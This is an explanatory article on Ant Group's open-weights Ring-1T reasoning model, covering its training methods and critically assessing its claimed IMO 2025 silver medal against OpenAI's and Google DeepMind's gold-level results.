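# Ring-1T, Ant Group's open trillion-parameter reasoning model, and its claim to an IMO 2025 silver medal

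## What is Ring-1T and how was it trained?

Ring-1T is a large language model with one trillion parameters, released in October 2025 by Ant Group, the Chinese financial-technology company that owns the payment app Alipay. It is a reasoning model (Ant calls it a "thinking model"), trained to write a long chain of working before its answer. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run the model. Ant reported that Ring-1T solved four of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians, and that this amounts to a silver medal.

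Ring-1T comes from Ant's Ling team, which publishes under the name inclusionAI. Richard Bian, the team's head of product, told the open-model newsletter Interconnects that the whole effort began in February 2025 and that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had inspired it (*Inside a Chinese frontier lab*). The team's Ling models answer directly, its Ring models reason first, and its Ming models handle images and other media as well as text. The first public Ling model, with 293 billion parameters, appeared in April 2025.

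Ant Group had released an early version, Ring-1T-preview, by 30 September, when TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources Ring-1T-Preview, a trillion-parameter reasoning model scoring higher than GPT-5* (2025) reported that the full model was still in training. Ant Group (2025) announced Ling-1T, a related trillion-parameter model that answers without long reasoning, in a press release on 9 October. Ring-1T followed on 13 October. The technical report, the Ling Team's *Every Step Evolves* (2025), is dated 22 October.

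### The claims, and how the IMO awards medals

The report's main scores for Ring-1T are 93.4% on AIME 2025 (an American qualifying exam whose answers are whole numbers), 86.72% on a Harvard-MIT student tournament, a rating of 2088 on problems from the competitive-programming site Codeforces, and 55.94% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles with hidden rules. The team also reports the silver-level IMO result and claims that Ring-1T is the first open reasoning model with a trillion parameters. Ant measured all the scores itself.

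IMO contestants face six problems over two days, each worth up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. The minimum score for each medal changes from year to year. Under the regulations quoted in *IMO medal boundaries*, medals should go to no more than half the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 3. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* list the 2025 minimums as 35 for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. Of 630 contestants, 72 won gold, 104 silver and 145 bronze, slightly more than half in total. Silver required six points more than in 2024, when the minimums were 22 for silver and 29 for gold.

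Four complete solutions score 28 points, the minimum for silver. One member of the British team won silver this way, with four sevens and two zeros, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). A contestant who lost one point on any of the four solutions and scored nothing on the other two problems would have received bronze.

### What "open" covers, and whether Ring-1T was first

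Ant released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell them with almost no conditions. Running the model still takes a lot of hardware. The sample instructions on the download page, inclusionAI's *Every Step Evolves*, split the model across 32 graphics processors in four machines.

The Ling team has not published its training corpus, though it describes the sources in general terms: web pages, books, code from GitHub, problem banks and synthetic questions. The European Open Source AI Index entry for the successor models, Ling-2.5 and Ring-2.5, lists the pretraining data as undisclosed and reports finding no training code, though Ant has published AReaL, the framework that ran part of the reinforcement learning. "Open weights" is therefore the accurate description. Bian more or less concedes this. He told Interconnects that people used to object when the team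 called its models open source, but that by 2025 every laboratory was using the phrase and nobody objected any more.

Ring-1T can be called the first open trillion-parameter model only if the claim is limited to reasoning models. Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, had released the weights of Kimi K2, which also has a trillion parameters, in July. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, recorded the release on 11 July and thought it might be the largest open-weights model yet. So TechNode was wrong to call Ring-1T-preview the first open system of its scale, and the Ling team's own papers describe Kimi K2 as an "open trillion-scale model". But K2 did not reason at length before answering, and Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2*, calls it "a reflex-grade model without long thinking".

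Moonshot's reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, also has a trillion parameters. It came out on 6 November, judging by the date of Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), 24 days after Ring-1T and 37 days after the preview. Ant's claim holds against these two rivals by a few weeks. The models also differ in tool use. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* advertises runs of 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls, while the Ling team admits it left tool use underdeveloped.

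### The base model and the worked solutions

Ring-1T was trained from Ling-1T-base, a model that had learned to continue text but had not yet been tuned to act as an assistant. *Every Activation Boosted* (Ling Team, 2025) describes this base model. Ling-1T-base is a mixture of experts (MoE), a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly every layer contains 256 small sub-networks, called experts. A router selects eight of them for each token, and one shared expert always runs. Each token uses about 51 billion of the model's trillion parameters. The Ling Team estimates that a dense network, which uses every parameter for every token, would need about seven times the computation to perform as well.

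The team trained the base model on 20 trillion tokens, raising the share of mathematics and code from 32% to 46% along the way. They then trained it on 150 billion more tokens that included long documents, followed by 600 billion that included chains of thought (written-out reasoning). The team credits this exposure to reasoning, before work on turning the base model into Ring-1T began, with raising the limit on what later training could achieve. They did nearly all the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, and found a gap of at most 0.25% between the two after 900 billion tokens.

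The first stage specific to Ring-1T was supervised training, in which the model learned to reproduce long worked solutions. These came from public collections, experts and other language models. Mathematics made up 46% of the examples, science and engineering 26%, code 20% and everything else 8%. The model trained on the full set three times.

Before this stage, the team tried to remove contamination, meaning test problems or their solutions that appear in the training data. *Every Step Evolves* specifies hashing and exact string matching for the worked solutions. Both methods catch copies but can miss reworded or translated problems. On the download page, inclusionAI describes broader filtering, by meaning as well as wording, at every stage, but concedes that rigorous cleaning for older benchmarks "remains a significant challenge". It gives this as its reason for testing on the IMO problems,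 which were only three months old.

### Reinforcement learning

The next stage was reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model tries problems and an automatic check decides whether each attempt earns a reward. For example, code has to pass test cases, and a Sudoku grid has to obey the rules. The team used problems in mathematics, code, science and logic, and rewrote its multiple-choice science questions so that the model could not guess from a list. Each training step used 480 problems with eight complete attempts, or rollouts, per problem, for a total of 3,840 attempts of up to 65,536 tokens each. Automatic checks work best when there is a definite result to compare. Olympiad proofs either have no such result or are graded on more than the result, so success in RLVR does not by itself show that a model writes sound proofs.

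The underlying method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares the eight rollouts for each problem with each other. Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if the rollout scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below.

The final stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects what people prefer. It covered instruction following, creative writing, safety and general usefulness. The prompts and preferences came partly from public collections of votes on chatbot answers. This stage was smaller, with 80 questions a step and a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the team ran it with ordinary GRPO, which had not been good enough for the long RLVR stage.

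### IcePop: when two engines disagree

Large-scale reinforcement learning normally uses an inference engine, optimised for speed, to generate the rollouts and a separate training engine to compute the parameter updates. Both load the same model, but they perform the arithmetic differently, so rounding errors lead them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training engine is therefore learning from text that, strictly speaking, came from a slightly different model.

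Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in the Ant post that introduced IcePop, found that the mismatch was larger in mixture-of-experts models than in a dense one. The router either selects an expert or leaves it out, so if two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change the selection, and the two engines then run different parts of the network. Long outputs make the mismatch worse because each token depends on all those before it.

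Other researchers have found the same problem. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) traces the instability in these models mainly to routers that behave differently in training and inference. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) attributes it to numerical noise that distorts how much each token counts, so that training in effect pursues a slightly wrong objective and further widens the gap between training and inference.

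The Ling team also proves a theorem about this compounding. Let δ be the gap between the engines, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more. Under four assumptions, once δ passes a threshold, each training step multiplies it by at least 1 + ημ/2, where μ is the step size and η is a positive constant. At 1% growth per step, for example, the gap would double in about 70 steps and grow sevenfold in 200. But one of the assumptions is that the error from using two engines increases the gap in proportion to its current size. That is already most of the conclusion, so the case for compounding rests on the experiments.

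IcePop's remedy is to ignore the tokens on which the engines disagree most. For each token, divide the probability from the training engine by the probability from the inference engine and call the ratio k. The token then receives a weight M(k):

M(k) = k if 0.5 ≤ k ≤ 5, and M(k) = 0 otherwise.

Three invented tokens show the rule at work:

| Inference engine's probability | Training engine's probability | Ratio k | Weight |
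|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 (dropped) |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 | 0 (dropped) |

The weight multiplies the usual GRPO term for that token, which is min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A). A is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than its group, and r is the factor by which the token's probability has changed since the model wrote it. Clipping r to a range around 1 limits how far a single update can move the model. A dropped token contributes nothing to the update, but the rest of its rollout still counts. The token in the middle row gets a weight of 1.2 because the training engine assigns it a higher probability than the inference engine did. The extra weight corrects for the inference engine sampling it too rarely.

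An earlier fix, truncated importance sampling (TIS), also reweights tokens by this ratio, but it keeps the extreme ones and limits their influence. The Ling team compared plain GRPO, TIS and IcePop on Ring-mini-2.0, a sibling with 16.8 billion parameters. Under plain GRPO the reward collapsed after 180 to 200 steps, while TIS and IcePop both stayed stable for 600. On AIME 2025, averaged over 64 attempts, IcePop improved the starting score of 63% "by over 14%" and finished ahead of TIS by a relative 6%. (The final score was about 77% if the 14% means percentage points, or about 72% if it is a proportion.) This comparison covers only one small model and one exam. On Ring-1T itself, the gap and the size of the updates grew rapidly under plain GRPO and settled down under IcePop. This is good evidence that IcePop kept the large run from collapsing, but it doesn't show how many points IcePop added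 to the final scores.

IcePop dropped only about 1 to 2 tokens per thousand in the small-model experiments. At that rate, a rollout of the maximum length would lose about 65 to 130 tokens. The dropped tokens tend to fall where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain, which may be where the reasoning changes direction.

The limits must be chosen carefully. When the team narrowed the range to between 0.5 and 2, training became unstable at once, even though the stricter rule removes more of the disagreement. A slightly wider range, from 0.4 to 5, still worked in the October report. Seven months later, however, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of IcePop's inventors, reported that the gap grew dramatically with those same limits. They also found that as training goes on, IcePop can mask fewer tokens while the gap keeps widening.

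They attribute the problem to a fixed ratio cutoff, which treats rare and common tokens alike. If the two engines give a token probabilities of 0.01 and 0.06, the ratio is 6 and IcePop drops the token over a difference of five percentage points. It keeps a token with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.95, a difference of 45 points, because the ratio is only 1.9. Their proposed replacement, KPop, reduces each engine's prediction to two outcomes, "this token" and "any other token", and measures the divergence between the engines. By that measure, the second pair is more than eight times as far apart as the first. However, the model page for a 2026 successor, inclusionAI's *Ring-2.6-1T*, still lists IcePop.

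### C3PO++ and ASystem

Some rollouts end after a few thousand tokens and others run to the limit, so if every step has to wait for the slowest one, expensive processors sit idle. C3PO++ avoids this by setting a token budget for each step. When the finished rollouts have used up the budget, the training engine updates the model with them. The system stores the unfinished ones, and the updated model continues them from where they stopped. The system discards rollouts that remain unfinished over too many updates.

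The team found that this made the rollout phase about 2.5 times faster and the whole step about 1.5 times faster. These figures are consistent if generating rollouts took a little over half of each step before the change. However, two or more successive versions of the model may now generate parts of a single rollout, which adds another mismatch. The team reported rewards close to those of the ordinary procedure and comparable benchmark results.

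ASystem is the software that coordinates this training across thousands of processors. It moves data in and out of graphics memory, copies updated parameters from the training engine to the inference engine in under ten seconds, and runs model-written code in isolated environments so that the automatic checks can score it. ASystem's reinforcement-learning component is AReaL, a framework Ant has published.

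### What the team admits

The team acknowledges that IcePop reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, and that the remaining numerical differences could still cause instability. Long reasoning also takes a lot of computation because the model keeps a conventional attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. The team had concentrated on reasoning in plain language and gave less attention to skills such as tool use.

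Ring-1T also has lesser faults, sometimes mixing languages, repeating itself or getting its own identity wrong. The preview had the same three problems. Its model card, inclusionAI's *Ring-1T-preview, Deep Thinking, No Waiting*, explains that the team deliberately did not train the model to identify itself by name, so that other developers could give it their own. For the finished model, the report attributes the problems to impure data and too little regularisation, the constraints that stop a model from copying the quirks of its training set.

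## What did Ring-1T do on the IMO 2025 problems, and does it amount to silver?

The Ling team ran Ring-1T on the six IMO 2025 problems inside AWorld, Ant's own scaffold (software that calls a model repeatedly, for example to draft, check and revise a proof). According to *Every Step Evolves*, the model solved Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 on its first attempt. Four perfect solutions are just enough for silver, so Problem 2 would have to make up any marks lost on those four. The report includes only one of the four proofs, which has a gap.

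### How the test worked

Ring-1T reasoned in ordinary language throughout. It ran no code and used no symbolic solver, a program that derives mathematical facts by fixed rules.

AWorld is a general framework for building agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, often with tools and sometimes in teams. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe one such team in *AWorld*. An execution agent works on the problem and decides when to call a guard agent, which is the same underlying model with a fresh prompt. The guard agent looks for logical errors and sends back corrections, which the execution agent uses to continue. The fresh prompt helps because the model can lose track of important details in a long solution attempt.

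The idea came from "solver-reviewer" systems for olympiad problems, in which one agent writes a proof and another criticises it. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang solved five of the six problems with such a system.

It is unclear how much the guard agent adds on olympiad proofs. Xie and colleagues tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of office and web-search tasks, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average score over three runs rose from 62.4% to 67.9%, but most of the difference came from the first run, where the two systems were 14 points apart, compared with one or two points in the others. The Ring-1T report cites a different AWorld paper, *AWorld* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments were also all on GAIA.

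An "attempt" is therefore presumably one run of the whole scaffold on one problem, which may include several drafts and reviews. Downloading Ring-1T and asking it Problem 1 once would not repeat Ant's test. The Ling team does not say how many drafts an attempt contained, whether Ring-1T also reviewed them, how many tokens an attempt used or how long it took. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours each, as Willison notes. The team also reports no IMO run of Ring-1T without the scaffold, so its results don't show how much of the score is due to the model rather than the scaffold.

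AWorld already had an IMO result from the summer. The front page of its code repository, inclusionAI's *AWorld*, lists five of the six 2025 problems as solved in six hours. The entry is dated 25 July 2025 and carries the slogan "Multi-agent collaboration beats solo models". The page doesn't identify the model used. It is very unlikely to have been one of Ant's own Ring models, given how badly the earlier ones did on the same problems (see the table below). My best guess is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the AWorld team was using for GAIA two weeks later, but nothing on the page confirms it.

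### The results, problem by problem

Ant ran two earlier models, Ring-flash-2.0 and Ring-1T-preview, on the same problems in AWorld. Ring-flash-2.0, a smaller model in the same family, was allowed three attempts. inclusionAI reported both models' results when it released Ring-1T-preview in late September.

| Problem | Ring-flash-2.0 | Ring-1T-preview | Ring-1T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not solved | partly correct | solved, first attempt |
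| 2 | not solved | partly correct | nearly complete proof, third attempt |
| 3 | solved, third attempt | solved, first attempt | solved, first attempt |
| 4 | not solved | partly correct | solved, first attempt |
| 5 | not solved | partly correct | solved, first attempt |
| 6 | not solved | no success reported | wrong answer |

Ring-1T went from solving one problem to solving four in about two weeks. The extra training may explain the improvement, but luck may too, since a single attempt at each problem is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed.

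Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. Ring-1T incorrectly answered 4048, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had done. That is the number of tiles needed if the bare squares run down the diagonal, with 2024 tiles for the staircase-shaped region on each side. A better arrangement of the bare squares needs only 2112 tiles, which is the correct answer.

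Very few contestants solved this problem either (six of 630, according to Willison). An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* cites ratings by the US team's coach, Evan Chen, that class only one of the 2025 problems as hard. Ring-1T solved four of the other five.

The Ling team gives two accounts of Problem 2. The report's introduction says Ring-1T solved four problems and partly proved Problem 2 "all within a single submission". The evaluation section and the download page, inclusionAI's *Ring-1T*, say the nearly complete proof came on the third attempt. These accounts are consistent only if "submission" means a final set of answers assembled after up to three attempts at a problem, which few readers would take it to mean.

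The difference matters for the score because a contestant submits one set of answers and is not told that the first two proofs failed. The team does not explain who or what decided that Problem 2 needed a third try.

### Is it 28 points?

Full marks on the four solutions would total 28 points, the cutoff for silver. If Problem 6 earns nothing, Ring-1T reaches silver only if it earns at least as many points on Problem 2 as it loses on those four solutions.

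With four perfect proofs, full credit on Problem 2 would bring the score to 35, the minimum for gold, while 6 out of 7 would bring it to 34, still silver. The team called the model's proof for Problem 2 "nearly complete", which suggests partial credit, but the model produced it on the third attempt. Only the first attempt would count under contest rules, and the team has not said what that attempt contained.

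So the silver claim depends heavily on whether the four proofs are really complete.

### Checking the proof of Problem 1

Appendix E of the report contains Ring-1T's solution to Problem 1, which a reader can check by hand. The problem concerns the points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1, which form a triangle with n points along each side. We must cover all of them with n different lines. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, meaning it is not horizontal, vertical, or parallel to x + y = 0. For n ≥ 3, how many of the n lines can be sunny?

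Ring-1T correctly answers 0, 1 or 3 and gives valid examples for all three cases, but its argument that no other number is possible is flawed.

Ring-1T's argument first bounds how many points the n − k non-sunny lines can cover, where k is the number of sunny lines. It concludes that they leave at least k(k + 1)/2 points uncovered, which is true, but Ring-1T gives no proof. They leave exactly that many when each non-sunny line in turn covers a whole side of the triangle that remains. The uncovered points then form a smaller triangle with k points along each side.

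The next claim, also true, is that each sunny line can cover at most (k + 1)/2 points of the smaller triangle, rounded down. Between one point on a sunny line and the next, x, y and x + y must all change, and at least one of them must change by 2 or more. Each takes only k different values in the smaller triangle, so the line can cover only about k/2 points.

For even k, the k sunny lines can then cover at most k × k/2 points, fewer than the k(k + 1)/2 that remain. For odd k of 5 or more, according to Ring-1T's proof, only three sunny lines can cover the maximum number of points per line, so the lines again cover too few. With k = 5, for example, they cover at most 13 of 15 points.

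All this works if the remaining points form a smaller triangle. But the non-sunny lines need not be sides, and for other choices the remaining points have a different shape. Take n = 4 and k = 2, with x = 2 and y = 2 as the two non-sunny lines:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 4 | left over | | | |
| y = 3 | left over | covered | | |
| y = 2 | covered | covered | covered | |
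| y = 1 | left over | covered | left over | left over |

The sunny line through (1, 3) and (4, 1) covers two of the five remaining points, but Ring-1T's limit allows at most one.

This does not make the answer wrong. Two sunny lines can cover at most four of the five points here, so the arrangement still fails, but the printed proof does not give this reason. More points remain than in the triangular case, but each line can also cover more of them, and a valid proof has to account for both.

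The missing step is short. The original triangle has 3(n − 1) points on its boundary. Any line that is not one of its sides meets the boundary in at most two points, so n such lines cover at most 2n boundary points. When n is greater than 3, 2n is less than 3(n − 1), so at least one of the lines must be a side, and sides are not sunny. Removing that line leaves n − 1 lines that must cover a triangle one size smaller, with the same number of sunny lines as before. Repeating this until three lines are left shows that k is at most 3.

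That leaves k = 2 to rule out in the triangle with three points along each side. If the one non-sunny line is a side, three points remain and no sunny line covers two of them, so the two sunny lines are not enough. If it is not a side, it misses all three points on the side parallel to it, and each sunny line can cover only one of those, so two are again not enough.

This step makes most of Ring-1T's counting unnecessary. I would call the flaw more than a slip in the write-up, because the step supplies the main idea of the impossibility proof.

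The report refers readers to the AWorld repository for the full IMO results, which may include a longer version of the argument. But the appendix presents the printed text as a detailed solution, and that text runs from the opening definitions to a final answer.

No official marking scheme for the problem appears to be public, so it is uncertain how many points Ring-1T would lose for the gap. The closest comparison is ByteDance's theorem-proving system, which took part in the 2025 contest. ByteDance Seed reports that the system had a correct construction for Problem 1 by the deadline but no full proof, and the IMO's graders gave it 2 points out of 7. Ring-1T has the constructions and part of an impossibility argument, so 2 points looks like a reasonable lower estimate and 7 looks unlikely.

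If Ring-1T earned 2 points on Problem 1, full marks on the other three proofs and nothing on Problem 2, its total would be 23. A British contestant with that score took bronze, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*. Ring-1T would then need 5 points on Problem 2 to reach 28. Even with 6 points on Problem 1, it would get bronze unless it earned a point on Problem 2.

### Who graded the proofs?

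The Ling team does not name a grader for Ring-1T's solutions, and no outside grading appears to be public. By contrast, IMO graders marked Google DeepMind's 2025 solutions, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

In *Are IMO results reliable?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called Alicia-Ross pointed to a complaint in the AWorld repository from someone who had reportedly won silver at the 2017 IMO. Alicia-Ross wrote that Ant kept promoting its IMO results without formally answering doubts about them, and asked whether professionals had evaluated the proofs. An inclusionAI representative replied that several gold medallists from the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad had cross-checked the proofs, with an analysis and a final judgment for each problem.

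That would be a respectable check, but the reply is about Ring-2.5-1T, a later model for which Ant claims gold. It linked to that model's solutions and did not name the medallists. It is not evidence that anyone checked Ring-1T's proofs in the same way, and a careful grader should have noticed the gap in Ring-1T's proof for Problem 1.

### Could the model have seen the solutions?

The problems became public in mid-July 2025, and worked solutions soon followed, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ring-1T was still in training when Ant released the preview at the end of September, so its training data may have included the problems and their solutions. Huang and Yang could avoid this risk by using models released before the contest, but Ant could not do so with Ring-1T.

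Ant replies that it filtered its training data, but it does not say whether it screened for the IMO 2025 problems or give the date of its newest training data. Using a recent contest protects against contamination from old web pages and problem collections, but not against contamination from any data the team gathered between July and October.

Ring-1T's answers offer some evidence against simple memorisation. It gave the wrong answer to Problem 6, 4048, even though the correct one had been public for months. Its proof of Problem 1 also lacks the boundary count, which a model reproducing a complete solution would probably have included. This doesn't rule out contamination on Problems 3, 4 and 5, where the model could have learned a key idea from a published solution and still written the proof in its own way.

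## How does the claim compare with the gold-level results of OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

Three months before Ring-1T came out, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 of 42 points on the same six problems. Both got full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and no points on Problem 6, which put them exactly at the minimum for gold. According to *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2025), no AI system had reached the gold threshold before.

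### How the two companies got their scores

Google DeepMind used an experimental version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced on 21 July, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, that IMO coordinators had graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. The model worked from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. To prepare it, Google had trained it on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about the IMO to its instructions.

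The IMO confirmed that the submitted proofs were complete and correct, but it did not review the system or the process that produced them. The claim that the system met the time limit therefore relies on Google's own statement.

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and arranged its own grading. Alexander Wei, one of the project's three core researchers, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the company had hired outside graders who were former IMO medallists. Three of them marked each proof and reached a unanimous verdict. Graders hired by the company are less independent than IMO coordinators, but OpenAI also published the proofs. The team considered having ChatGPT tidy the prose, which Wei called "a little atrocious", but posted the originals.

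OpenAI reported that its model worked under the same time limits as human contestants, with no tools or internet access. The system ran many lines of work in parallel and had what the researcher Noam Brown called "a multi-agent component", which the team would not describe in much detail. On Problem 6, the model used a lot of computation and then replied that it had no answer, while Ring-1T gave a wrong answer.

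OpenAI's researchers credit their result partly to progress in reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, such as proofs. Ring-1T's training instead relied mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This may partly explain why the model reached the right answer to Problem 1 but left a gap in the proof.

### The three results side by side

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Ring-1T |
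|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 | 35 | 28, if all four solutions earn full marks |
| Announced | 21 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | October 2025 |
| Grader | IMO coordinators | three former medallists hired by OpenAI | none named |
| Time limit | 4.5 hours a session | 4.5 hours a session | none reported |
| Attempts | one submission | one submission | first attempt on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5; third on Problem 2 |
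| Scaffold | parallel thinking, few details | parallel and multi-agent, few details | AWorld; code public, settings for this run not reported |
| Published proofs | all five | all five | Problem 1 in the report, which refers readers to AWorld's repository for the rest |
| Downloadable weights | no | no | yes |

The main weakness of Ant's claim is the lack of a named grader, because a single lost point could turn the silver into bronze. Ant also had about three months after the contest in which it could have trained on published solutions, while OpenAI and Google announced their scores within days.

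Ring-1T's printed proof of Problem 1 omits the step showing that, when n is at least 4, one of the lines must cover a whole side of the triangle. Epoch AI found that both gold-level systems proved this step, though they needed paragraphs of algebra for what Evan Chen's reference solution covers in a sentence.

Ant's great advantage is that other people can rerun its model. Anyone with the hardware can give Ring-1T the same problems repeatedly, with and without a scaffold, and count how often it succeeds. Outsiders could not do this with either gold-level system. OpenAI said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Google promised a version of Deep Think to selected testers and then to subscribers, but the public version Epoch AI tried in August was not the one that won gold.

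Downloaded weights also don't change, so a researcher could run the October 2025 version of Ring-1T on the IMO 2026 problems. Those problems did not exist when Ant trained the model, so the test would rule out contamination. Until someone publishes such a test, the open weights make Ant's claim easier to check but no more likely to be true.

### How much can a scaffold add?

In the week of the gold announcements, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons of scores unless the test is controlled and someone other than the competing teams chooses the method. He compared AI entries to a human contest in which all six members of a national team work on each problem together and the team leader hands in only the best solution. Students who might not always win bronze under normal conditions might then win gold reliably.

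MathArena, a project of researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tested public models with a fairly simple scaffold (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). Six models each wrote 32 proofs per problem and compared their own proofs in a knockout tournament. Only the winning proof went to human graders. Two graders marked it independently, without knowing which model had written it, under a scheme that the graders had drawn up to resemble the IMO's. The scores are averages over four runs.

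GPT-5 scored highest with 16 points (38%), three points short of bronze. Google's public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came second. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the only one of the six with open weights, came last.

| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
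| Total | 16.0 | 13.3 | 2.9 |

Even these modest scores depended heavily on the tournament. One judge read some of the 32 drafts and estimated that without it, the models would probably have scored below 10% (about four points). The estimate is rough and based on a brief look, but it suggests that choosing among drafts more than doubled the best scores.

Huang and Yang got much better results from Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training. Their pipeline prompts the model to write a rigorous solution and then to improve it. The second prompt matters because Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request and almost always used them all on the first draft. The same model, with different instructions, then checks the proof step by step and lists errors and unjustified claims. The model revises the proof and the check starts again. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five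 checks.

With this pipeline, Gemini completely solved five of the six problems, after scoring 31.6% in MathArena's evaluation. Grok 4 and GPT-5 also solved five, and none of the three models solved Problem 6.

The comparison probably makes the pipeline look better than it is. MathArena averaged four runs and used outside judges, while Huang and Yang could rerun their system until it accepted a proof. Their evidence is the proofs they printed. Their first experiments also included hints to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2, though they later solved both without hints, using more compute.

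In a cleaner test, MathArena ran Huang and Yang's code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students that took place after the code was published. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% in the pipeline, which would have moved it from 92nd place to third among 434 contestants.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) provides similar evidence from the IMO 2026 problems. It compares five models in their providers' own coding agents with the same models in AutoFyn, the scaffold it introduces. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, rose from 20.7 points to 32.0 and moved up a medal band. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points, and Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both setups. None of the models below the frontier solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs, so a scaffold can't make up for every weakness in a model. The AutoFyn team was testing its own product, although three former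 IMO medallists reviewed the grading.

That team graded strictly, giving 7 points for a complete proof and 0 for one missing an essential step. By this standard, Ring-1T would get no points for its printed proof of Problem 1 or its "nearly complete" solution to Problem 2, so its total would be at most 21, a bronze.

GLM 5.2's gain of about 11 points is larger than the nine points that separated bronze from silver at IMO 2025. Ant's score therefore reflects both Ring-1T and AWorld, and nobody can work out the model's share without a run of Ring-1T alone. *Every Step Evolves* reports that in Ant's own tests on contests with short numerical answers, Ring-1T scored above Gemini 2.5 Pro and below GPT-5. In MathArena's test on the IMO problems, with 32 drafts per problem, those two models scored 13 and 16 points respectively. If Ring-1T is about as good as they are at writing proofs, it would probably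 have missed bronze in that test.

The same reasoning applies to the gold medals, since OpenAI and Google also did more than have a single model write a single proof. AWorld solved five problems in July, which suggests that the scaffold could already produce a better result than Ring-1T achieved with it.

### How much could these six problems show?

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that even the gold results revealed little about how far AI's mathematical abilities had advanced. It used Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, on which 5 is very easy for an IMO problem and 50 is "brutal". Chen rated Problem 1 at 5, Problems 4 and 5 at 15, Problem 2 at 20, Problem 3 at 25 and Problem 6 at 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 has had five problems rated 25 or below.

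AI systems had already solved problems with difficulty ratings above 25. Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30 by May 2025, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at IMO 2024. Any system whose limit lay between 25 and 50 would have scored 35 points in 2025, so that score could reflect either a modest advance or a large one. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because each system had one submission and proved all five results without a logical gap.

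However, the ratings describe difficulty for people, and different problems are hard for models. Problem 1 was the easiest for humans, yet GPT-5 averaged only 2.3 points on it in MathArena's test. Epoch AI itself attributes the trouble with Problem 1 to weak spatial intuition. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini scored any points on Problem 2, which is rated easier than Problem 3. Public models had solved or nearly solved Problems 3, 4 and 5. Producing complete proofs of Problems 1 and 2 as well was a bigger step than one would expect from the ratings.

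This makes Problem 1 especially important for Ring-1T. A correct solution would lift the model from bronze to silver and set it apart from the public models of that summer, but the printed proof is flawed. Ring-1T therefore looks weakest on reliability, which is what Epoch AI found most impressive about the gold results.

Scores from different years also aren't directly comparable. Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 points too, at IMO 2024, but they solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty. The hardest problem Ring-1T solved is rated 25, and the much smaller Ring-flash-2.0 had solved it too. Google's 2024 systems, however, took two to three days and needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages, whereas Ring-1T read and wrote ordinary mathematics.

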